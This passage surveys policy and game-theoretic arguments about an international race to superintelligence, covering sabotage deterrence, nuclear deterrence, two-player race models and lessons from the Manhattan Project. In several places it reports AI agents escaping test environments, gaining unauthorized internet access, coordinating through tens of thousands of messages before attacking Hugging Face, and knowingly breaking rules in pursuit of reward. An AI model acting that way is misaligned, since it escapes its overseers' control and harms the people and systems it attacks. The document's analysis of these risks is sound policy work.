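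Sabotage that succeeds might not achieve much either. Abecassis points out that developers can restart from the last good version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the few war games Abecassis knows of, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides down without stopping either.

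The RAND commentary makes a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A threatened state loses its AI project if it gives the project up, and also if it ignores the threat and suffers an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that no attack comes.

A made-up example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a government. Suppose the government values dominance at 1,000, the project costs 50, and sabotage stops it nine times in ten. Going ahead is still worth 100 on average, twice its cost. The government would stop only if sabotage worked more than 95 percent of the time, or if its rivals threatened something besides the project. A cautious government might stop at a lower success rate, and one that feared a rival would win in its place might continue at a higher one.

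Threatening something besides the project turns deterrence by denial back into deterrence by punishment. Abecassis expects that MAIM would need such threats to work, and he considers them much more dangerous because the two sides would be threatening each other's wider economies or armed forces.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. The government would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system with proper verification. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up most of the analogy with MAD. Slowing a determined rival for a few years is useful mainly if states use that time to negotiate.

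Mazarr recommends the opposite of MAIM on protecting data centres. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to disperse and harden its data centres in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI industry, and they too draw on the Cold War, in which peace depended on exposed cities and protected weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to be exposed like cities, while Mazarr wants them protected like missile submarines. A large data centre serves ordinary customers and might also produce a decisive weapon, so the Cold War analogy doesn't show which of them is right.

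### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon disagrees with MAIM's assumption that nuclear weapons would not be enough to protect a country from a rival with superintelligent AI. To escape nuclear retaliation, the country leading in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. He doubts that AI could provide either.

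A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned in an attack that, as Rodriguez's guests also pointed out, nobody can rehearse. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, it would succeed about 37 percent of the time. Real plans include backups, so this figure is too low, but the attacker would have no good way of knowing by how much. An AI could simulate the attack, but it would have to base the simulations on guesses about the same untested equipment.

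The defender could make all of this harder by adding decoys, keeping its control systems off outside networks, and using printed code tables to confirm orders. If AI sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the defender could move its missile submarines to a large inland lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. The effects of a cyberattack on the links between leaders and their missiles would probably wear off in time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

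Fearon finds perfect missile defence even less likely. Attackers can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and they don't need missiles at all. Smugglers bring drugs into the United States despite great efforts to stop them, and a small nuclear device could enter the same way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

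Aschenbrenner made the opposing claim that AI could find hidden submarines and stop missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also think this is possible, and add that AI might find mobile launchers. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can already combine data from phones, satellites, drones and other sources to track moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this with American car insurers, which use a phone app to detect when a customer brakes, speeds or lets a teenager drive.

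The comparison works better for some weapons than for others. The crew of a mobile launcher may carry phones and drive on roads that satellites can photograph, but a submarine at depth gives off far fewer signals. Destroying all of an arsenal at once is also much harder than tracking most of it. Bracken himself says that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter, which supports Fearon's argument more than the case for a first strike.

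Fearon's argument is weakest on timing, because most of his countermeasures take months or years to put in place, and he says how quickly a state reacts will depend on its politics and organization. In Bostrom's fastest scenarios, the defender would not have that long. But the attacker would also need time to build the sensors and interceptors its AI had designed. Hacking, however, needs no new factories, so a country that relies on nuclear weapons has good reason to secure its control systems now. On balance, Fearon's case looks strong for the United States and Russia, which have large and varied arsenals, and weaker for a country with a few dozen warheads.

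In the same volume, Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government might still attack first if it wrongly expected that its rival could disarm it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach very different conclusions about who was ahead.

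### What a lead is worth if Fearon is right

If nuclear deterrence survives, the leader in AI can't safely conquer another nuclear power, however rich it gets and however good its drones are. It also can't force such a country to give up anything the country considers vital, because the country can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. That rules out the quickest routes to dominance over China or the United States, and Fearon concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify panic or very costly policies. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and other weapons.

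This also removes much of the reason for MAIM. A government that trusts its nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence and less reason to risk a war by attacking it. It also has less to gain from building its own. In the example above, a government that valued first place at 300 instead of 1,000 would expect to gain 30 from a project that cost 50, so it would not start. However, nuclear retaliation does not deter an AI that has escaped its makers' control, and a state might still want to sabotage a reckless project for that reason alone.

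A lead in AI would still be worth having. Fearon expects that AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or minor territory from one that has them, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The leader could also outgrow its rivals economically. Nuclear weapons protect a rival from invasion, but they would not stop its share of the world economy from shrinking a little every year, because at no point would a nuclear threat be believable.

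Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany rely on an American promise to defend them, which may be enough against China or Russia but gives them no protection from the United States itself. Nigeria and Indonesia have no such promise.

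## The view that racing is a mistake even for the winner

Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and the proponents of MAIM disagree about how much a country would gain from a lead in AI, but they agree that it is better off winning than losing if it keeps control of its AI. Other writers think that condition matters most, because a country that hurries may lose control of what it builds, and it would then have been better off if nobody had raced.

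### Racing without a race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that although AI companies are clearly trying to go fast, this doesn't show that going fast is in their interest. She gives the example of chess champions who play chess hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, because they have misunderstood how to win.

She compares the AI race to a group of cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. A horse may be full of treasure or enemy soldiers. People in one city can see their neighbours hauling horses in, but they can't learn from that what is inside their own.

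Grace cares about the difference because people use the race to justify putting others at serious risk. They also use it to justify giving up on agreements, since they assume rivals are committed to winning. Both justifications hold only if moving faster benefits whoever does it.

The Trojan horse image leaves open whether a city should let the horse in. That depends on how likely the horse is to hold soldiers rather than treasure, and on how much harm the soldiers would do compared with what the treasure is worth. If nine horses in ten held treasure and the tenth held a few thieves, most cities would take the chance.

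### A danger to the builder

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who believes the usual case for racing should also believe that the dangers of racing are likely and deadly. They start by assuming that the first superintelligence would overwhelm any army. If its makers lost control of it, it could overwhelm theirs too.

The same assumption makes losing control more likely. One country can get so far ahead only if AI improves extremely fast, as in Bostrom's shorter takeoffs. Fast improvement leaves engineers little time to test whether methods that controlled the last system still work on the next one. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control.

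This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner, who expects a very fast takeoff and a decisive advantage. It shows that the danger rises with the size of the advantage to be won, but not how high the danger gets, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. The argument is weaker against someone who expects slow progress, but that person also has less reason to race.

They add that a superintelligence could be dangerous at home even if it stayed under control. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Even if the United States won a race it had entered to protect democracy, it might lose its own democracy as a result.

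Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung compare an AI race with older arms races in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. States in an arms race have always risked being overtaken or provoking a war, but an AI race adds the risk of losing control of the weapon itself. Developers train AI by rewarding results, which doesn't tell them why a system behaves well or whether it will continue to outside training. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

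Some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everybody, including the winner of the race to build the bomb. Katzke and Futerman recount that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. But the physicists calculated the risk before the first test and found it negligible. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence this way, and informed people's estimates of it range from almost nothing to near certainty.

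### A model with two players

A small model shows why the size of the risk matters. Two governments each decide whether to build superintelligence. Each values winning at 1, losing at -1, a disaster at -9 and both holding back at 0. Whoever builds first loses control with probability p, and if both build, each has an even chance of being first.

A government that builds alone gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −9 with probability p, which averages 1 − 10p. If both build, the gains from winning and the losses from losing cancel out, so each averages −9p. A government that holds back while the other builds averages −1 − 8p.

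| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Build alone | 0.50 | -1.0 |
| Both build | -0.45 | -1.8 |
| Hold back alone | -1.40 | -2.6 |

At a risk of 5 percent, building is better whatever the other government does. Building yields 0.50 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and -0.45 instead of -1.40 if the rival builds. So both build, although both would prefer to hold back together. In this prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would need enforcement because each side would gain by cheating.

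At 20 percent, a government whose rival holds back does worse by building than by holding back too. If the rival builds, the government still does better by building (-1.8) than by holding back alone (-2.6). This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is now stable if each side trusts the other to hold back, and a race is stable if neither does.

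The switch comes where building alone is worth as much as mutual restraint. If W is the value of winning and D the value of disaster, this happens at a risk of p = W/(W + |D|), which here is 10 percent. A government that valued winning at 9 would gain by building alone until the risk reached 50 percent. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If winning were worth only 0.5 for that reason, the switch would come at about 5 percent.

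The switch depends on comparing building alone with mutual restraint. The rival wins in neither case, so the formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose. If China is holding back, "We can't let China get there first" is therefore not a reason to build.

The race for the bomb was much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the chance of burning the atmosphere was negligible. People who say the AI race has the same structure are assuming that the risk of disaster is low, that winning is worth a great deal, or that disaster wouldn't be much worse than losing, though many of them don't say which.

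### How much trust restraint needs

Both governments in the model use the same estimate of the risk, p. Suppose instead that Washington puts the risk at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 5 percent. Beijing will build regardless of what Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, will build too, so the less worried government decides for both. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that, in development generally, the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone.

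Even governments that agree about the risk may not trust each other. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, a government does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is building is below 56 percent. At a 12 percent risk, that limit falls to 19 percent, so a fairly small suspicion would restart the race. The limit also depends on how much a government fears losing. If it considered losing as bad as disaster, its limit at a 20 percent risk would fall from 56 percent to 20 percent.

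Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control. It builds because that is the smaller risk. If inspections cut the chance that China will build it to 5 percent, the United States would hold back.

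They think this is achievable because inspections would not have to be perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that the other is cheating. The threshold is this high only because they chose payoffs that make mutual restraint much better than any other outcome.

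Their argument also depends on being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They accept that states would refuse inspections of all AI, which would expose too many military and commercial secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres that satellites can see, and that no part of the economy would depend on it yet. But the companies most likely to build one also sell AI to the public, so the two may be hard to separate in practice.

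*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that, when the risk of disaster is high enough, want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first.

Another assumption in the model is that only the first AI matters, because its owner could prevent or contain any later one. If a second AI could also cause a disaster, racing becomes a worse choice. Suppose both governments build, each system has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping control, and either escape is a disaster for everybody. The combined risk is then 36 percent, and the average payoff when both build is -3.24. A government that holds back alone still averages -2.6, which is now better. With these payoffs, once the risk from each system passes about 11 percent, a government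 should hold back even if it knows its rival is building.

### Pausing in other models

In the simple model, holding back means that nobody ever gets superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a pause as a delay for safety, after which one of two states still wins. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it faces a 15 percent risk of disaster. The paper measures the harm from a disaster in multiples of the value of a safe win.

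For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, the formulas give two thresholds. If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does, and above that, each will pause whatever the other does. If luck plays a larger part, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

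When states are unequal, the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because cutting corners is its only real chance. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, and the simple model leaves it out. It weakens the case that a country with a comfortable lead could make AI safe simply by slowing down on its own.

The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They expect that room to grow as concern about AI rises, but much of their evidence of government concern dates from 2023 and 2024, when countries held safety summits and set up safety institutes. Rendall and colleagues find that the current Trump administration has shown little concern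 about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want.

In those models, each side decides once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge about safety advances at its own steady pace. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is a race. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both possible equilibria, and when it is high, restraint is the only one.

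These results resemble the simple model's prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, with a third stage that requires no trust. They also show how firms could slow down without a treaty. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which takes away most of what the rival hoped to gain. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### How rivalry affects safety

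In the discussion so far, a builder's risk has been the same with or without competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works and does not cause a disaster.

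A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's win would be for it. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each sets its safety at the maximum ability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams, a maximum ability of 1 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Having five teams instead would raise that chance to 80 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team case would remove the danger.

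Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum ability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, maximum ability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum ability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in contention, and a leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. When enmity is low, as in the last row, full information can be safer than partial information because a team that knows it is well ahead has no reason to take risks.

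Fudenberg and Koh find almost the opposite. In their model, firms find restraint harder to sustain if they can hide new abilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model make one choice and can't react to each other afterwards, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how hard to race. Governments and companies can watch each other for years, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 result the better guide to an agreement. The 2013 result is still a reason to worry about publishing who is ahead when no agreement exists.

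People may also behave worse than their joint interests would suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game where unsafe development earned more points in every round but added to a player's own risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each, compared with 68 for two who never did, before accounting for the final risk. The unsafe players would therefore do worse if that risk exceeded about 13 percent. The main finding was that falling behind led players to develop less safely, which fits the behaviour of the lagging state in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

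### What the companies have agreed to

Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. The companies have nevertheless continued development. One would expect this in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so their statements don't show which of the two they are in. Critics suspect a simpler motive and warn that government limits could protect the established firms from competition.

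On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

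Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before. He models three laboratories going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, they take 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent.

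The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that if a single laboratory slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit comes only when the rule binds every laboratory. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, much as Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add danger.

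### The race with Germany

Even in a stag hunt, a government will build if it believes its rival is building. That belief may be wrong, as it was in the best-known case, the Manhattan Project. Haydn Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?* that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret, hoping that nobody would use it for a weapon. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up the subject because they feared Germany would get there first.

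The scientists who pressed for an American bomb had good grounds to fear a German one. Many were Jewish refugees who knew what Hitler might do with it. German chemists had split the uranium atom, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Roosevelt approved a full effort to develop the bomb in October 1941, after British scientists concluded that one was feasible.

In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort. Belfield gives three reasons. Heisenberg and his colleagues expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Heisenberg also could not promise that a chain reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. German physicists continued modest reactor research, but Germany never built the huge factories a bomb required. The United States achieved its first chain reaction that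 December, six months after its only serious competitor had dropped out.

Accounts differ on when the Allies learned that Germany posed no nuclear threat. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular history article, Britain knew by summer 1942 that German heavy water, a material used in reactor research, was going to several separate laboratories. This suggested small experiments, since a bomb project would have concentrated the work in one place. The British did not tell Washington. Preston (2017) concludes that the Allies did not learn there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered.

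These accounts are compatible. Scattered deliveries of heavy water suggest a small programme, but they can't rule out a large one hidden somewhere else. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* describes how Allied leaders kept worrying about Heisenberg. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

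Work on the American bomb continued. The United States was still fighting Japan, it had spent most of the money, and the scientists were close to finding out whether the bomb would work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project, but almost everybody else stayed. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. They reminded the president that they had begun the work to defend the country against Germany.

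Belfield thinks the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the United States would hardly have spent up to 0.4 percent of its national income a year on them in peacetime. He suggests that the great powers might have had a better chance of controlling the bomb if it had come after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculation. The British study would have existed anyway, and a government that knew a bomb was possible might have built one as soon as relations with Moscow went bad.

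The usual reply is that the fear was reasonable at the time, which seems right for 1939 to 1942. Germany considered a large programme before rejecting it, so there was a real chance of a race until June 1942. A small probability of Hitler having the only atomic bomb justified a great deal of spending. The reply is weaker for 1943 and 1944, when the project kept growing even though the Allies had some evidence of German weakness.

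Belfield's other main example, the American missile buildup of the late 1950s, is harder to excuse. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. American officials had also underestimated the Soviets earlier, when they expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take about ten years and it took four.

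Better intelligence about Germany might not have stopped the American government from building the bomb. Rotblat changed his mind after the news from Strasbourg, but policy stayed the same. If the decision was a prisoner's dilemma, the United States was better off with the bomb whether or not anyone else built one. In a stag hunt, information about the rival matters much more, because a government that learns its rival is holding back has a selfish reason to stop.

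The evidence on whether China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the United States were in a desperate race. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one. But Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. This is a company's investment plan rather than a national crash programme, but the Allies were alarmed by weaker evidence in 1942.

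## The view that both histories are poor guides to AI

Alibaba hopes to sell what it builds with that money, whereas nobody planned to sell atomic bombs to the public. Some writers think differences like this make the Manhattan Project a poor model for AI. They argue that the usual lessons of the nuclear case depend on facts about bombs that aren't true of AI, though they don't deny that AI is powerful or dangerous.

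Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, looked at who controls nuclear weapons and AI, and how safely. The same month, two experts made a broader case in *Foreign Affairs*, in an essay that the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian. Each difference these critics name undoes a different conclusion.

### A technology with many uses

AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, can be used across the whole economy. Nuclear technology has far fewer uses, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that its peaceful uses are fairly easy to separate from its military ones. A power station can run on fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The separation is a little less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since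 France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for its power stations. But AI has no such separation, since a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

This undermines Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a version of the nuclear bargain. Countries that gave up the bomb lost very little economically. Sweden and Switzerland dropped their programmes because of the expense, and neither became poorer for it. Giving up advanced AI would mean losing gains in most industries, so the leader would have to offer far more in return. The leader also couldn't easily share AI's peaceful uses while withholding the dangerous ones, because the same model is capable of both. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear comparison also makes people too hopeful about controlling the spread of models.

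A second conclusion that may not apply to AI is that whoever gets the technology first gains an advantage at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI itself, to limit how fast it transforms society. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima needed an aircraft and a trained crew, whereas a hospital that wants AI to diagnose its patients has to change its records, staffing and rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

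People who hold this view usually compare AI to electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives both as examples of transformative but "normal" technologies. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that such technologies take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. On this view, a country that led in AI would resemble the first country with power stations more than the United States in August 1945.

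Slow institutions can limit the lead that AI gives. Suppose a new fighter aircraft takes ten years, with two spent on design and eight on testing, manufacture and training pilots. An AI that made design instantaneous would still leave an eight-year programme. But if a cyberattack takes ten months, with eight spent finding weaknesses and writing code, an AI that made those steps instantaneous would cut it to two months.

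So the argument looks strong for hospitals and air forces, but weaker for the activities that matter most to Bostrom and Aschenbrenner, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for anyone else to reorganize. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organization, STABL, and want better evidence on subjects including the prospect of AI improving itself.

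### A lead that belongs to a company

The US government owned every American atomic bomb, but most notable AI models come from companies. Klyman and Piliero note that firms built 51 of them in 2023 and governments built two. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could affect millions of people, but AI executives answer mainly to investors, while a president answers to voters, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order.

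This undoes the conclusion that a state with a lead can decide what to do with it. In 1946 the American government could offer to give up its bombs because it owned them all. A president who wanted to make a similar offer about AI would first have to get control of models that belong to private firms, and the government's relations with those firms can be bad. In the same War on the Rocks article, Gibbons writes that the Defense Department called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give way on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts found the department's action unlawful.

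Still, this difference comes from law and politics, and a government could change it quickly in an emergency. Private firms also did much of the Manhattan Project's work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, under government contract.

Nuclear states also guard their weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. Gibbons mentions exceptions, such as the limited first release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which gave trusted users time to fix weaknesses in their software. But she thinks AI would be harder to guard even if companies tried harder. Unlike warheads, AI agents can try to escape. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files and found a way out of their test environment.

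This difference is therefore a problem for anyone who expects the methods that kept warheads secure to work for AI. It also makes AI more dangerous than the analogy implies, so a critic of the analogy can still worry about AI.

### No test to mark the date

In 1949 paper filters on American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials wouldn't believe it until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would leave no such trace, and people might take a long time to agree that it had arrived.

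We can say the American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years because one nuclear test marks its start and another marks its end. Two well-informed people could disagree about whether an AI monopoly had started, so a forecast that it will last "about four years" would be hard to check. Critics of MAIM raised the same problem about deciding when to order sabotage.

The experts in Foreign Affairs are more concerned with politics. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, and the fear it caused helped produce controls. AI has had no comparable event. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The incidents alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage. The experts doubt that incidents so remote from most people's lives can sustain support for long-term oversight.

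If this view is right, people who expect fear of AI to lead to a treaty can't cite the nuclear case as evidence. That case isn't very encouraging anyway, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, even though everyone could see the destruction.

Missiles are also easier to count than models. American and Soviet negotiators could agree on numbers of launchers because satellites could photograph the silos. Their agreements therefore don't show that governments could limit AI models in the same way. The difference matters much less for a treaty on data centres. Klyman and Piliero, who mostly reject the nuclear comparison, accept that the best models need advanced chips and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

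### Copies

Soviet spies stole a lot of information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a thief with suitable chips could start using it almost immediately. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download, and users can cheaply remove their safeguards with a little extra training.

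Because AI is easy to copy, the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades is not good evidence that only a few will ever have very advanced AI. Easy copying also makes it less likely that the leader will dominate, since a rival can skip the research.

But a rival that steals a model still needs chips to run many copies of it. Suppose the leader has enough chips for ten million AI workers and the rival has enough for only 100,000. The rival's workers would be just as good, but it would have one percent as many. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on the number of automated scientists, so the possibility of theft isn't enough to refute it.

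### The nuclear record is itself in dispute

The Foreign Affairs essay also argues that causes other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. People often credit the treaty with preventing the 15 to 25 nuclear states that President Kennedy predicted in 1963 would exist within a decade. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs after heavy American pressure, which combined promises of protection with threats to withdraw military support. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it despite outside opposition.

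People who hold this view also doubt that careful diplomacy explains why there has been no nuclear war in eighty-one years. Luck may have played a large part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships.

A government that copied the treaty for AI might therefore be copying a part that mattered less than American pressure. But this is a reason to study the nuclear case more closely. If pressure on allies was what stopped South Korea, the useful question about AI is how much pressure a country leading in AI could put on countries that depend on it for chips.

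### The same objections to the war

Few people have criticized the comparison with the Second World War, because few make it. Much of the case against the nuclear comparison also applies here. A country can buy both American and Chinese AI, whereas it could not fight for both sides in 1942. Because AI is a product with many uses, a government may never face a single decision like Brazil's to enter the war. Instead, the country may gradually move towards one supplier through thousands of purchases by banks, schools and ministries.

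If this argument is right, it no longer follows that every country will have to choose a side, at least while the leaders are willing to sell to everyone. The argument would be much less convincing if the leaders made loyalty a condition of supply, as Amodei's coalition would with chips. Countries would then face a choice closer to the one neutrals faced in the Second World War.

### What a bad fit can still teach

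Hatz replies that people can learn from the nuclear case without assuming that AI is much like it. To find the 43 works in her review, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "Atoms for Peace". She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear experience, and found more in their reference lists. She left out any that hardly engaged with a nuclear case or theory, or that gave no advice about AI.

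They fall into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of a transformative technology, including physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret. Others cover international security and strategy, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A third group covers international institutions and agreements, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A fourth covers safety rules within one country.

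Hatz finds that many of these works don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. Some use concepts from nuclear strategy to describe where AI differs. In one model she reviews, which combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race, spending on safety can increase the danger because developers then release immature systems sooner. Other works use the nuclear case as a warning. If an agency modelled on the IAEA could not keep track of software, it is better to learn that before creating one. Governments also discussed sweeping plans for international control in the 1940s, which makes it easier to propose something equally ambitious now.

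This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop using the comparison altogether, but it doesn't justify using the comparison to make forecasts. Learning that inspectors can't count models is useful, yet it doesn't help predict how long an AI lead will last or whom it will harm. Hatz's review also can't show whether the analogy does more good than harm, because she reviewed work by people who had already decided to use it.

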